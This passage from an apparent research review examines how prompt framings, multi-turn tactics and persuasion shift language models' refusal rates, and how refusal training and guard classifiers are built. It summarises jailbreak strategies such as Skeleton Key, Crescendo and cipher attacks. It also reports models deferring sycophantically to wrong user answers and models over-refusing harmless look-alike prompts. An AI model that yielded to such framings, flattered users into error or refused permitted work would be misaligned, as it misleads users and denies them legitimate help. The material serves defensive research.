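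The study used one version of each seed in each form. All were in English, and nearly all came from one generator, which was also one of the 16 target models. The instructions to the generator paired some grammatical forms with another property, asking for "conditional, hypothetical" and "nominalized, abstract" versions, so the results can't separate the effect of grammar from that of hypothetical or abstract framing. Rewriting an instruction as a hypothetical question could also change the request from producing a finished text to describing one.

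### What the request asks the model to produce

Rewriting a request to ask for an explanation can make a model much more likely to answer it. Jordan collected requests from public test sets that a model sometimes answered and sometimes refused. Most asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send. For 265 pairs of a model and a request it had refused at least once, Jordan had a language model rewrite the request to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The target models answered 263 of the 265 rewritten requests on all four tries. If rewriting had made no difference, they would have answered about 29 on all four tries by chance.

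Asking for an explanation is not necessarily a successful attack. For the bank-password seed, it would mean asking how deceptive messages work instead of asking for one, which changes the intent and may make the request harmless. But the change is a serious confounder when measuring other elements. If a generator adds a staff-training frame and also turns "write a message" into "explain such messages", the frame will appear to lower the refusal rate even if it has no effect. Jordan did not run a control with paraphrases that ask for the same product, so some of the effect could come from rewording alone.

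A stated good cause had no detectable effect in a smaller test. Jordan compared 88 pairs of requests that differed only in who would benefit. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the prosocial versions and 76.5% of the self-serving ones, a difference of −1.7 points (95% interval −10.7 to 6.8). This result might extend to the educational purpose in the bank-password seeds, but the test covered only one model, and the interval includes a reduction in refusals of up to 10.7 points.

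### A large request followed by a smaller one

Jordan tested door-in-the-face, a technique that makes people somewhat more likely to agree to a small request after refusing a larger one. Each of the 60 small requests asked for one critical opinion about a type of institution, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. The larger version asked the model to rank every institution of that type, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Each model received each small request ten times on its own and ten times after the larger one. An answer counted as compliance only if two judges from other companies both classified it that way.

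| Model | Asked directly | After the larger request | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 (28.2 to 45.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | +25.8 (17.2 to 35.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | +16.7 (8.2 to 25.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 (4.8 to 22.7) |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 (−1.8 to 12.5) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | −2.2 (−6.0 to 1.7) |
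| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | −15.5 (−22.7 to −8.3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 (−25.3 to −6.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 (−31.5 to −15.2) |

The technique raised compliance on four models, lowered it on three and had no clear effect on two. The average change across all nine was +4.6 points, but only GPT-5 mini's result was close to that.

A further control helps to explain the split. In some conversations the large request was on an unrelated topic, so the small one was not a retreat from it. Making this unrelated request first raised compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and lowered it by 30.5 on Haiku 4.5. A related large request led to more compliance than an unrelated one on all nine models, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, and the difference was statistically significant on seven. The retreat itself therefore seems to raise compliance on every model. But models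 differ in how they behave after refusing something, and on some of them the drop in compliance after a refusal outweighs the gain from the retreat.

The Opus 5 result needs some caution because the model fully refused the large request in only 57.5% of the conversations. In the rest, it had often already supplied part of the ranking. It answered the small request 42.3% of the time after a full refusal, compared with at least 97% otherwise. The increase is still 33.7 points when only conversations with a full refusal are counted, averaged over the 49 requests that had at least one, but this selects conversations by the model's behaviour.

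The increase also disappeared when Jordan repeated the test on other requests. Across 399 pairings of six models with borderline requests from the public test sets, no model showed a significant increase. On Opus 5 the estimate was −13.3 points, although with only 30 requests the interval was −33.3 to 6.7. The kind of product seems to matter here too. In a separate set of requests, the technique added 20.5 points when the small request asked for an opinion or explanation and subtracted 11.7 when it asked for something usable. These figures pool six models with one conversation per condition, and Jordan treats them only as evidence of the effect's direction.

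These results don't measure the risk from malicious prompts, because Jordan used the harmful requests in the test sets only for an initial screening and never tried the technique on them. But they show that an earlier turn can change the answer to an identical final request by tens of points, so developers who test seeds as single messages may miss a large effect.

### Persuasion

Research on persuasion has used more objectionable requests, but few kinds of them. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested principles from social psychology, such as authority, commitment and unity, on GPT-4o mini. The model complied with 72.0% of prompts that used one of the principles and 33.3% of matched control prompts.

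The figures in *Call Me A Jerk* come from only two requests, one asking the model to insult the user and the other asking how to synthesise lidocaine, a regulated drug. Repeating these conversations did not add any seed prompts, and the first request sought nothing more harmful than rudeness. The project's page now describes the experiment as preliminary and refers readers to a larger one.

That larger experiment, in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), covered 126,000 conversations with three newer reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Persuasion raised compliance with requests about synthesising regulated drugs from 35.3% to 51.3%. If half the conversations were controls and all were independent, the margin of error on this 16-point increase would be about half a point. The estimate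 would then be precise for these requests, but it doesn't show how persuasion affects requests for fraud or malware.

The increase in 2025 was 38.7 points, more than twice as large. The requests changed along with the models, and the earlier average included the insult, so the difference doesn't show that newer models resist persuasion better.

Jordan compares the two lines of work on GPT-5 mini, since both used the same fixed version of it. The strongest principle in the 2026 experiment was commitment, in which the model appears to have already agreed to something smaller. It raised the share of requests that GPT-5 mini did not refuse from 32.7% to 65.8%. Jordan's retreat from a larger request produced no significant change on that model. But the requests in one experiment were about drugs and those in the other were about institutions, so the difference in results may come from the requests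 as much as the techniques. "Not refused" is also a looser measure than a harmful answer, because it can include replies too vague to use.

### Pressure on the model to agree

An and colleagues had far more seeds, about 30,000 exam questions, but all were harmless. The table shows their coefficients as odds ratios for a model giving in to a wrong answer the user suggested. An asterisk marks effects significant at the 5% level. The paper's tables give significance levels but no confidence intervals.

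| Element | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt favouring agreement | 3.2* | 9.7* | 2.0 | 5.0* | 5.5* | 5.1* |
| Orders to obey | 0.55* | 6.7* | 0.58* | 1.8* | 1.8* | 2.6* |
| Mild insults | 0.91 | 3.3* | 0.73 | 1.1 | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| Approval that depends on compliance | 0.62* | 6.9* | 2.1* | 1.2 | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| Demand to accept the user's reality | 1.2 | 109* | 1.6* | 3.5* | 3.4* | 4.9* |

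The system prompt has the most consistent effect. Telling a model to keep the user satisfied made all six models more likely to accept the wrong answer, though the increase for Qwen3-Max could be due to chance. It also made all six significantly less accurate. Orders to obey had opposite effects on different models. They made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max less likely to accept the wrong answer and more likely to answer correctly. An and colleagues suggest that firm instructions may make these two models follow the task and its answer format more strictly.

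The near-zero figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last row averages two opposite effects. The demand to accept the user's reality multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.6 under the system prompt that favours truth and by about 0.4 under the one that favours agreement. For Qwen3-Max, the corresponding figures were 5.1 and 0.5. A developer who tested such a demand under only one system prompt could reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

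An and colleagues conclude that open models are more vulnerable than closed ones, but GPT-5, a closed model, has the largest odds ratio in every row. Its ratio of 109 also needs careful reading, because a model that picks the wrong option may be following the instruction to treat the user's account as true. A model that does this on an exam question might still refuse to write a fraudulent message.

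### Risk in the prompt and risk in the answer

All of these experiments compare prompts by the answers they get. Rating the prompts themselves is easier, but a prompt's rating may be a poor predictor of the answer's severity. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) examined this with 1,250 prompts that annotators at Microsoft wrote to cover sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. GPT-4 answered 289 of them and GPT-5.1 the other 961, with no content filter. Annotators then rated every prompt and every answer separately, from 0 (safe) to 3 (high severity).

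The answer was less severe than the prompt in 61.0% of cases, equally severe in 35.8% and more severe in 3.20% (95% interval 2.36% to 4.33%). Of the 40 more severe answers, 32 (80%) followed prompts rated completely safe, though with so few cases the interval for that share is wide (65% to 89%).

By these counts, 109 of the 854 prompts rated harmful (12.8%) drew an answer with some harmful content, compared with 32 of the 396 rated safe (8.1%). The difference is 4.7 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 8. A filter that checked answers only after harmful prompts would have missed those 32 answers, which were 23% of the harmful ones, though 29 of them were rated only 1. It would have caught every answer rated 3, since all of those followed prompts rated harmful.

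The harm category made a clearer difference. When a prompt contained sexual content, 24.9% of the answers did too, compared with 7.3% to 11.3% for the other three categories. The intervals for these differences all exclude zero, even after allowing for three comparisons.

This is an observational study, so it can't show which element of a prompt caused a severe answer. Its scale also rates the content of an answer, not whether the answer would help someone cause harm. In one example, a safe statement about a historical torture device led to an explanation of how the device injured people, and annotators rated the answer 2 for violence. The bank-password message would probably score 0 in all four categories, because fraud isn't one of them.

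Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 600 public prompts, with answers from six models. The share of answers that were more severe than their prompts ranged from 3.5% for GPT-4.1 to 9.7% for Grok 4. Sexual content again persisted most often, at 27.1%. Violence persisted at a rate of 20.6%, compared with 8.3% in the first set.

GPT-5 assigned the ratings in the public test, but Hu and colleagues' own check shows that it rates answers poorly. They compared its ratings of the original 1,250 pairs with the annotators' ratings in each harm category. When GPT-5 marked a prompt as harmful, the annotators agreed 82% of the time, but for answers they agreed only 23%. GPT-5 also missed about half of the answers the annotators marked as harmful. Almost half of its errors on answers involved educational or explanatory framing.

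Errors of that kind could bias an estimate of a single element's effect. Suppose a staff-training frame leads the target model to write more explanatory answers, and the judge often misclassifies such answers as harmful. Adding the frame would then raise the measured attack success rate even if the model gave no more harmful help. A developer can check for this by having people rate a sample of answers to prompts with and without the frame, then comparing the judge's error rates on the two sets.

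### Which effects recur and which reverse

| Element | Distinct prompts | Models | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional form | 100 harmful prompts | 16 | More harmful answers on all 16 |
| Larger request first | 60 requests for opinions | 9 | More compliance on 4, less on 3, unclear on 2 |
| Persuasion principles (2026) | Requests about regulated drugs | 3 | More compliance on average |
| System prompt favouring agreement | About 30,000 exam questions | 6 | More wrong answers accepted on 6, significantly on 5 |
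| Orders to obey | The same questions | 6 | More wrong answers accepted on 4, fewer on 2 |

The evidence is strongest that the conditional form raises risk, because the outcome measured was harmful answers and the effect always went in the same direction. However, all 16 models were open-weight, and the largest closed models may behave differently. The persuasion results come from closed models and a risky request, but the range of requests was so narrow that the results may not generalise.

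When the direction of the effect differs between models, a model's ordinary refusal rate doesn't predict how it will react. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered Jordan's small requests about equally often when asked directly, at 29.3% and 24.7%. But the larger request moved them in opposite directions, and its effects on the two models differed by 59.5 points. Developers also can't safely assume that a newer version will behave like its predecessor, since the effect on Opus 4.8 was about half as large as on the older Opus 4.5.

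It is mostly unknown whether the estimates would hold with a different generator or template. Klerings and colleagues used one generator, An and colleagues used one fixed wording for each element, and Jordan used one template for all 60 requests. Jordan's preparatory work suggests that a refusal rate measured on generated prompts can depend heavily on the instructions given to the generator. Jordan counted a generated request as usable only if Opus 5 refused it at least once in four tries. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked from a written description of the target form, 10% of its requests were usable, compared with 70% when it instead saw examples that Opus 5 had refused and others that Opus 5 had answered.

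The effect of an element could vary less between generators than the overall rate does, because the same generator writes each prompt both with and without the element. But the effect could still vary, especially if one generator softens the request when it adds the element and another doesn't. A developer could test this by having two generators from different model families write both versions of the same seeds, then comparing the two estimates of the effect.

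## How are variants used to train refusals and filters?

Developers use variants to train the target model to handle malicious prompts safely, or to train a guard classifier that blocks the prompts or the answers. Many developers do both. A retrained target model can decline the harmful part of a request and still help with the rest, but the retraining can damage its other abilities. A guard leaves the target model unchanged and is easier to replace, but it can only allow or block.

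### Pairing prompts with refusals

The simplest way to change the target model is supervised fine-tuning. The developer pairs each malicious prompt x with a desired answer y, usually a refusal, and adjusts the model's parameters θ to make that answer more likely. In *Data is All You Need (Almost)*, Zeng, Dabas and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained a code-writing model for a security contest run by Amazon, and they give the standard loss:

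L = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | y_<t, x)

Here y_t is one token (a word or part of a word) of the desired answer, y_<t is everything before it, and p_θ is the probability that the model assigns to that token. Training reduces the loss, L. If the model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 2%, that token adds 3.9 to the loss. At 98%, it adds 0.02. Harmful answers become less likely only because the refusal becomes more likely, as no term in the loss penalises them directly.

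The variants supply the prompts for refusal training, but the developer still needs a good response to each one. In 2023, Deng and colleagues used stock refusals. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a detailed refusal to each plain harmful request, then reused it as the response to the jailbreak made from that request.

Poor answers can undo the benefit of good prompts. Jiang and colleagues noticed that some answers in their general training data began with a refusal and then complied, so they removed every answer with refusal keywords before adding their own. They also found that a model trained on existing public safety data gave harmful answers to 66.0% of the plain requests in HarmBench, a public test set, compared with 59.1% for a model trained without safety examples. They attribute this to some of the public data coming from comparisons between two answers, where the preferred answer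 only had to be better than the other one.

### Learning from preferences and rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses such comparisons as they were intended. Each training example contains a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻. Zeng and colleagues give the loss as

L = −log σ(β [log p_θ(y⁺ | x) − log p_θ(y⁻ | x)])

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which the paper sets to 0.1, controls how strongly the gap between the two answers affects the loss. The usual version also compares these probabilities with those of a reference model, which discourages large changes.

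For the bank-password seed, y⁻ could be the deceptive message and y⁺ a refusal that offers a list of warning signs instead. If the model assigns both the same probability, the loss is 0.69. If the refusal's log-probability is 20 higher, the loss falls to 0.13. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, DPO directly lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the refusal. Developers can collect suitable examples of y⁻ by sending variants to the target model and saving any harmful answers it gives.

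Zeng and colleagues report that improving their synthetic data helped more than adding DPO. But their contest model changed in many ways between versions, so this is weak evidence about DPO in general.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The judge can therefore score answers that nobody thought to include in a dataset, such as a refusal followed by half of the harmful instructions. But if the only reward is for refusing malicious prompts, the model can earn the maximum score by refusing every prompt.

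### Training the model to ignore the disguise

Safety-trained models usually refuse harmful requests that are stated plainly. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. The model's own response to the plain request is the training target, so nobody has to write a refusal.

An earlier version of the method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), records the model's answer to a plain request, then uses supervised fine-tuning to make the model give the same answer to the jailbreak version of that request. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) argues that this teaches models to memorise the wording of the training examples, and proposes on-policy consistency training (OPCT) as an alternative.

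OPCT starts with two copies of the same model. The student sees the jailbreak x̃ and writes an answer. The teacher, whose parameters stay fixed, sees only the plain request x and assigns a probability to each token in the student's answer. The training signal for token t is

δ_t = log π_θ(y_t | y_<t, x̃) − log π_T(y_t | y_<t, x)

where π_θ is the student's probability and π_T is the teacher's. If the student begins with "Sure" at a probability of 60%, and the teacher would have done so at 0.1%, δ is 6.4 and training makes that opening less likely. If both would have begun with an apology, δ is close to zero. The student keeps writing new answers as it changes, so the training always applies to its current behaviour.

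Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, each with one jailbreak variant. Most variants came from the collection that Peng and colleagues published, and all used role-play or invented scenarios. They then tested the models on 100 other requests with variants of the same type. A judge gave each answer that was not a refusal two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how convincing it was and one for how specific it was. An attack counted as successful if the ratings added up to at least 8.

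The researchers also trained an attacking model separately against each defended model, using 15 of the test requests, then gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 others. The table shows the percentage of requests for which an attack succeeded, followed by percentage scores on three ability tests: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and IFEval (following precise instructions about an answer's form).

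| Model | Training | Fixed jailbreaks | Trained attacker | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 31.6 | 95 | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| | BCT | 0.0 | 16.9 | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| | OPCT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 37.8 | 100 | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| | BCT | 4.1 | 12.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| | OPCT | 0.0 | 1.2 | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 36.2 | 94 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
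| | BCT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| | OPCT | 1.1 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

Both methods stopped nearly all the fixed jailbreaks, and they differed clearly only against the trained attacker. The paper gives inconsistent figures for BCT's average failure rate against this attacker. The abstract implies 13%, the main text gives 5%, and the per-model results in the table average 9.6%.

The zero for BCT on gpt-oss-20b probably doesn't show that the model learned to recognise attacks. After training, it solved under 7% of the mathematics problems, so it may have been too damaged to write a convincing harmful answer. Han and colleagues also say that the BCT version refused many more harmless requests than the OPCT version.

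OPCT also substantially reduced some capabilities, despite the phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on the science questions and 22 on mathematics, and Qwen3-4B lost 16 on following instructions. BCT used a learning rate ten times higher on all three models, which could account for some of the extra damage it did. OPCT also took far more computation, about 16 hours of training compared with 0.3 for BCT.

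Consistency training has two requirements that matter for a developer with a few seeds. First, the model must already refuse the plain request. If it would write a deceptive bank message when asked directly, there is no refusal to extend to the variants. Second, each variant must keep its seed's intent, or the model will learn to refuse harmless requests too.

It can be debatable whether a model should refuse even a faithful variant. In one of the paper's examples, the plain request asks for a phishing script, and the variant asks for a film scene in which a scammer tries to get someone's banking details. The OPCT model refuses to write the scene. A developer who wants to allow such scenes in fiction would need to leave this pair out of training.

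### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI changed the goal of training in 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that teaching a model when to refuse makes it depend too much on how a prompt sounds. Their example is two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model, trained to refuse, answered the request worded like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one.

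Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, instead rewards the model for being as helpful as its safety policy allows. It begins with supervised examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. An alternative that serves the user's wider goals also counts as helpful. For the bank-password request, a finished deceptive message might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving no reward. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, giving 0.1. An offer to write a list of warning signs might score 0.6 and 1, giving 0.6, so training would favour it.

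Basing the reward on the answer could make training on variants less sensitive to labelling mistakes. If a variant has drifted into a harmless question, a reward for refusing would teach the wrong behaviour, but an answer-based reward would still favour helping. The judge must then recognise harmful detail in an answer, and Hu and colleagues found that judges can be worse at rating answers than prompts. The prompt's intent also still matters, because OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information would normally be allowed.

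To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. They sent both models about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, each prompt four times. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It was about as safe as the other model on harmless and malicious prompts, though slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Its unsafe answers were usually less severe than the other model's.

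Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from how the scale is defined, because a plain refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores at least 2.

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The differences between GPT-5 and o3 were similar or larger, but those models also differ in design, data and general ability. Since the prompts came from ordinary traffic, these results are only weak evidence of how well the method resists people who keep rewriting a jailbreak until it works.

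### Training a filter

A guard classifier gives each text a probability p of being harmful. Its training examples have a label y, which is 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss for a malicious variant is 0.11 if it gets a score of 0.9 and 2.3 if it gets 0.1, so confident mistakes influence training the most. When similar texts have different labels, the average loss is lowest if the score equals the share of them labeled harmful.

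The developer then chooses a score above which the guard blocks a prompt. The scores depend on the mix of training data, so they don't give the probability that a prompt in real traffic is malicious. Suppose half of the training prompts are malicious but only one in 1,000 real ones is. If the prompts are otherwise similar, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a real probability of about 0.9%. The developer therefore has to set the threshold using ordinary traffic as well as variants.

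Filtering answers is harder, because chatbots show their answers as they write them. A filter that waits for the whole answer would delay every user, and one that checks each piece separately could miss harm that builds up gradually. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers include an output filter that, after every token, scores everything written so far. If the score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

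To train this filter, Anthropic gives every partial answer the label of the complete one. The first few words of a harmful answer therefore count as harmful even if they look innocent. If 30% of the training answers with a given opening turn out to be harmful, the loss at that point is lowest when the filter gives the opening a score of 0.3. The full loss is

L = λ × L_next + Σ BCE(y, p_T′)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy above, p_T′ is the score after T′ tokens, and the sum covers every position in the answer. L_next, weighted by λ, is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which helps prevent the filter from overfitting.

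In use, the filter stops an answer as soon as a token's score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7 and the scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, it stops at the third token, so the later drop to 0.4 makes no difference. Training on the highest score so far (0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8) reflects this better than training on each score separately, but only the highest-scoring token then produces a training signal, which can make learning unstable. Anthropic starts with the separate scores and gradually moves to the highest score over the first three-quarters of training.

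An output filter can't detect harm in an answer that makes sense only alongside the prompt, such as one written in a code the user defined. Anthropic therefore trains its input filter to block attempts to set up such codes.

### Contrast prompts and the WildJailbreak experiment

Both routes also need contrast prompts, so that the model or guard doesn't learn to reject every prompt framed as staff training. The WildJailbreak experiment provides some of the clearest evidence of how much contrast prompts matter.

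WildJailbreak has four types of example. For the bank-password seed, they would look like this:

| Type | Number | Bank-password example | Answer in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | A direct request for the deceptive message | Refusal |
| Plain harmless | 50,050 | A question about choosing a strong bank password | Help |
| Harmful jailbreak | 82,728 | The request within a staff-training exercise | Refusal |
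| Harmless jailbreak look-alike | 78,706 | The same exercise, asking for warning signs | Help |

Jiang and colleagues added 50,000 examples of each type to 300,000 general training examples with the refusals removed. They trained Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on the mixture, then repeated the training with only some of the types. The table shows how often the resulting models gave harmful answers and how often they refused harmless prompts, in percent. "DAN" is a separate collection of jailbreak templates that people wrote.

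| Safety examples | Harmful: plain requests | Harmful: WildJailbreak attacks | Harmful: DAN attacks | Refused: plain harmless | Refused: harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Both harmful types | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
| Both plain types | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Both jailbreak-style types | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
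| Plain harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Harmful jailbreaks only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 7.2 | 54.8 |

Comparing pairs of runs shows what each type of data contributed, although no run left out just one type. Adding harmful jailbreaks to the plain harmful requests cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 58.2% to 0.2%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts in the same style from 2.0% to 54.4%. In another pair, adding such harmless prompts to the harmful jailbreaks cut these refusals from 54.8% to 2.8%, while the attack success rate rose only from 1.0% to 2.5%.

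A model trained only on harmful jailbreaks still gave harmful answers to 32.1% of plain harmful requests, and adding plain harmful examples to the training data reduced this to 5.7%. A developer who trains only on elaborate variants could therefore leave the model open to the simplest version of the same request. Adding plain harmless prompts to the plain harmful ones had a smaller effect, lowering refusals of plain harmless questions from 10.4% to 6.4%.

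The harmless look-alikes also seem to have made the model safer against the DAN templates, whose success rate fell from 44.3% to 16.0%. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps a model trained only on harmful jailbreaks learns to recognise WildJailbreak's style, which the DAN templates don't share. With harmless examples in the same style, it would have to learn to tell prompts apart by what they ask for.

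In a shorter version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues report that as few as 2,000 safety examples brought a clear improvement. It took up to 60,000 safety examples, alongside 150,000 general ones, to reach an average score of about 95% across blocking harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. These figures are for a model with no earlier safety training, so a developer who only wants to add protection against one new jailbreak may need far fewer examples.

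Zeng and colleagues made contrast prompts by having a language model edit malicious requests just enough to make them harmless, while keeping their form and context. In their example, a request for a ransomware attack becomes a question about how such attacks work "at an educational level" and how to reduce the risk.

The educational wording reveals which version is harmless, much like the protective phrases that Dherin and colleagues banned from their contrast prompts. A developer can avoid this by adding the wording to some harmful prompts and leaving it out of some harmless ones.

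### Finding failures, expanding them and retraining

A developer can repeat the process, using the prompts the model fails on in each round as seeds for the next. Deng and colleagues did this in 2023 with Alpaca, an early open model with no specific safety training. They tested it on a set of generated attack prompts and used those that still drew harmful answers as examples for generating similar ones. They then trained the model to refuse the new prompts and tested it again on the original set, repeating these steps until it resisted that set well enough.

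The table shows average harm scores from GPT-3.5, on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after this training. The first test set came from the same generator as the training prompts.

| Model | Original prompts | Same generator (160 prompts) | Handwritten (51 prompts) | Other generated (200 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Before training | 8.49 | 6.63 | 4.12 |
| | 40 | 0.01 | 2.14 | 1.69 |
| | 80 | 0.06 | 2.08 | 0.96 |
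| | 240 | 0.01 | 1.96 | 0.93 |
| 13B | Before training | 8.30 | 6.33 | 3.44 |
| | 40 | 1.07 | 3.39 | 1.83 |
| | 80 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| | 240 | 2.97 | 4.57 | 1.53 |

Forty original prompts were enough to bring the smaller model's harm score on prompts of the same kind almost to zero, though prompts from other sources still drew more harmful responses. The larger model, however, did worse with 240 original prompts than with 40 on two of the three test sets. Deng and colleagues found that repeated training sometimes made the models add stray text after a refusal, which raised their harm scores. This happened most often when the researchers reused the same prompts in every round instead of generating new ones.

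Scores on five tests of reading and reasoning changed little, and the largest drop was about six points. But none of these tests contained harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and training paired every attack prompt with a refusal. Given the WildJailbreak results, it seems likely that the models also refused many legitimate requests written in the style of the attacks.

Two years later, Zeng and colleagues ran a more elaborate loop for a contest that tested whether a model refused to write malicious code and whether its ordinary code was free of security flaws. They started with examples from a taxonomy of attacks, trained a first model, collected its failures, and wrote corrected answers to them. They trained the next version on the old and new examples together, then attacked it with three automated methods and added the resulting failures to those that opposing teams had found in the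 contest.

To expand the set of failed conversations, a language model identified three techniques that the attacker had used in each one. The resulting 983 techniques were sorted into seven groups. For each failed conversation, a generator wrote three new ones, each combining one of the original techniques with two from other groups. When the corrected answer contained code, an automated scanner checked it for security flaws, and a language model repaired any that the scanner found.

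The attackers also changed tactics during the contest. They relied heavily on direct malicious requests and gradual boundary-pushing at first, then made more use of role-play and false claims about security in later rounds. A loop that expands only past failures will always lag somewhat behind such changes, which is a reason to include outside attackers as well as the team's own generators.

Only 336 of the 16,695 examples in the final refusal data were direct requests expanded from contest results; most came from the taxonomy and automated attacks. To keep the model useful, the team also used 55,374 examples of ordinary or harmless requests, including 5,469 synthetic ones paired with attacks. The team's entry placed second in the first tournament and won the second. These rankings are for the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of the retraining loop.

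Zeng and colleagues found that models better at refusing malicious requests tended to write less secure code, and vice versa. They therefore trained two versions of a model on the same data, but repeated the refusal examples for one and the secure-coding examples for the other. The refusal version responds to each prompt first, with up to 100 tokens. If these contain a word such as "sorry", "cannot" or "unable", the system sends the user a fixed refusal. Otherwise, it discards the tokens and the other version answers.

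The refusal version acts as a guard classifier, although the team trained it to write refusals. Its keyword check is crude because a helpful answer explaining why a program "cannot" open a file would also trigger the refusal. A classifier trained with binary cross-entropy would avoid this problem and let the team adjust the threshold.

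## Does the training hold against prompts the system has not seen?

A prompt can be "unseen" in three ways. Suppose a developer trains a guard classifier on variants of the staff-training seeds. A new prompt may contain a different request in the same framing, such as a trainer asking for a message about invoice fraud. It may alter the framing, such as by presenting the same exercise with the sensitive words misspelled. Or it may be part of a new kind of attack, such as one that builds up to the request over a long conversation when every seed was a single message.

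A new request should be the easiest for the guard to catch, because it still comes in a frame the guard has learned, whereas a new kind of attack may share neither wording nor structure with the training data. A high score on "unseen" prompts therefore means little unless we know which of these the researchers tested.

### The Rapid Response benchmark

In 2024, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well a defence adapts after a developer sees only a few attacks. They simulated a developer who observes one or more successful examples of each of six attack strategies, generates variants of those examples, updates the defence, and then faces new attacks. Some of the new attacks used the same strategies, and others used an altered form of each.

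| Strategy | How it works | Altered form used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A model keeps rewriting a prompt until the target complies | Also translates, misspells or breaks up some words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in an unfinished table or program | Hides it in an unfinished paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the target to add a warning instead of refusing | Adds a second instruction that favours compliance |
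| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads towards the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in a simple code | Uses a different code |

Peng and colleagues drew three non-overlapping sets of 100 requests at random from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. They used one set for the training attacks, one for the tests of known forms and one for the tests of altered forms. Even the easier tests, on known forms, therefore used requests that were not in the training attacks.

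The target models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, each behind the guard model Llama Guard 2. An attack succeeded if it got past the guard and the target model then gave an answer that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge labelled harmful. All of these models are now old, so the figures below don't describe current systems, but few later studies have tested expansion from such a small set of seeds as directly.

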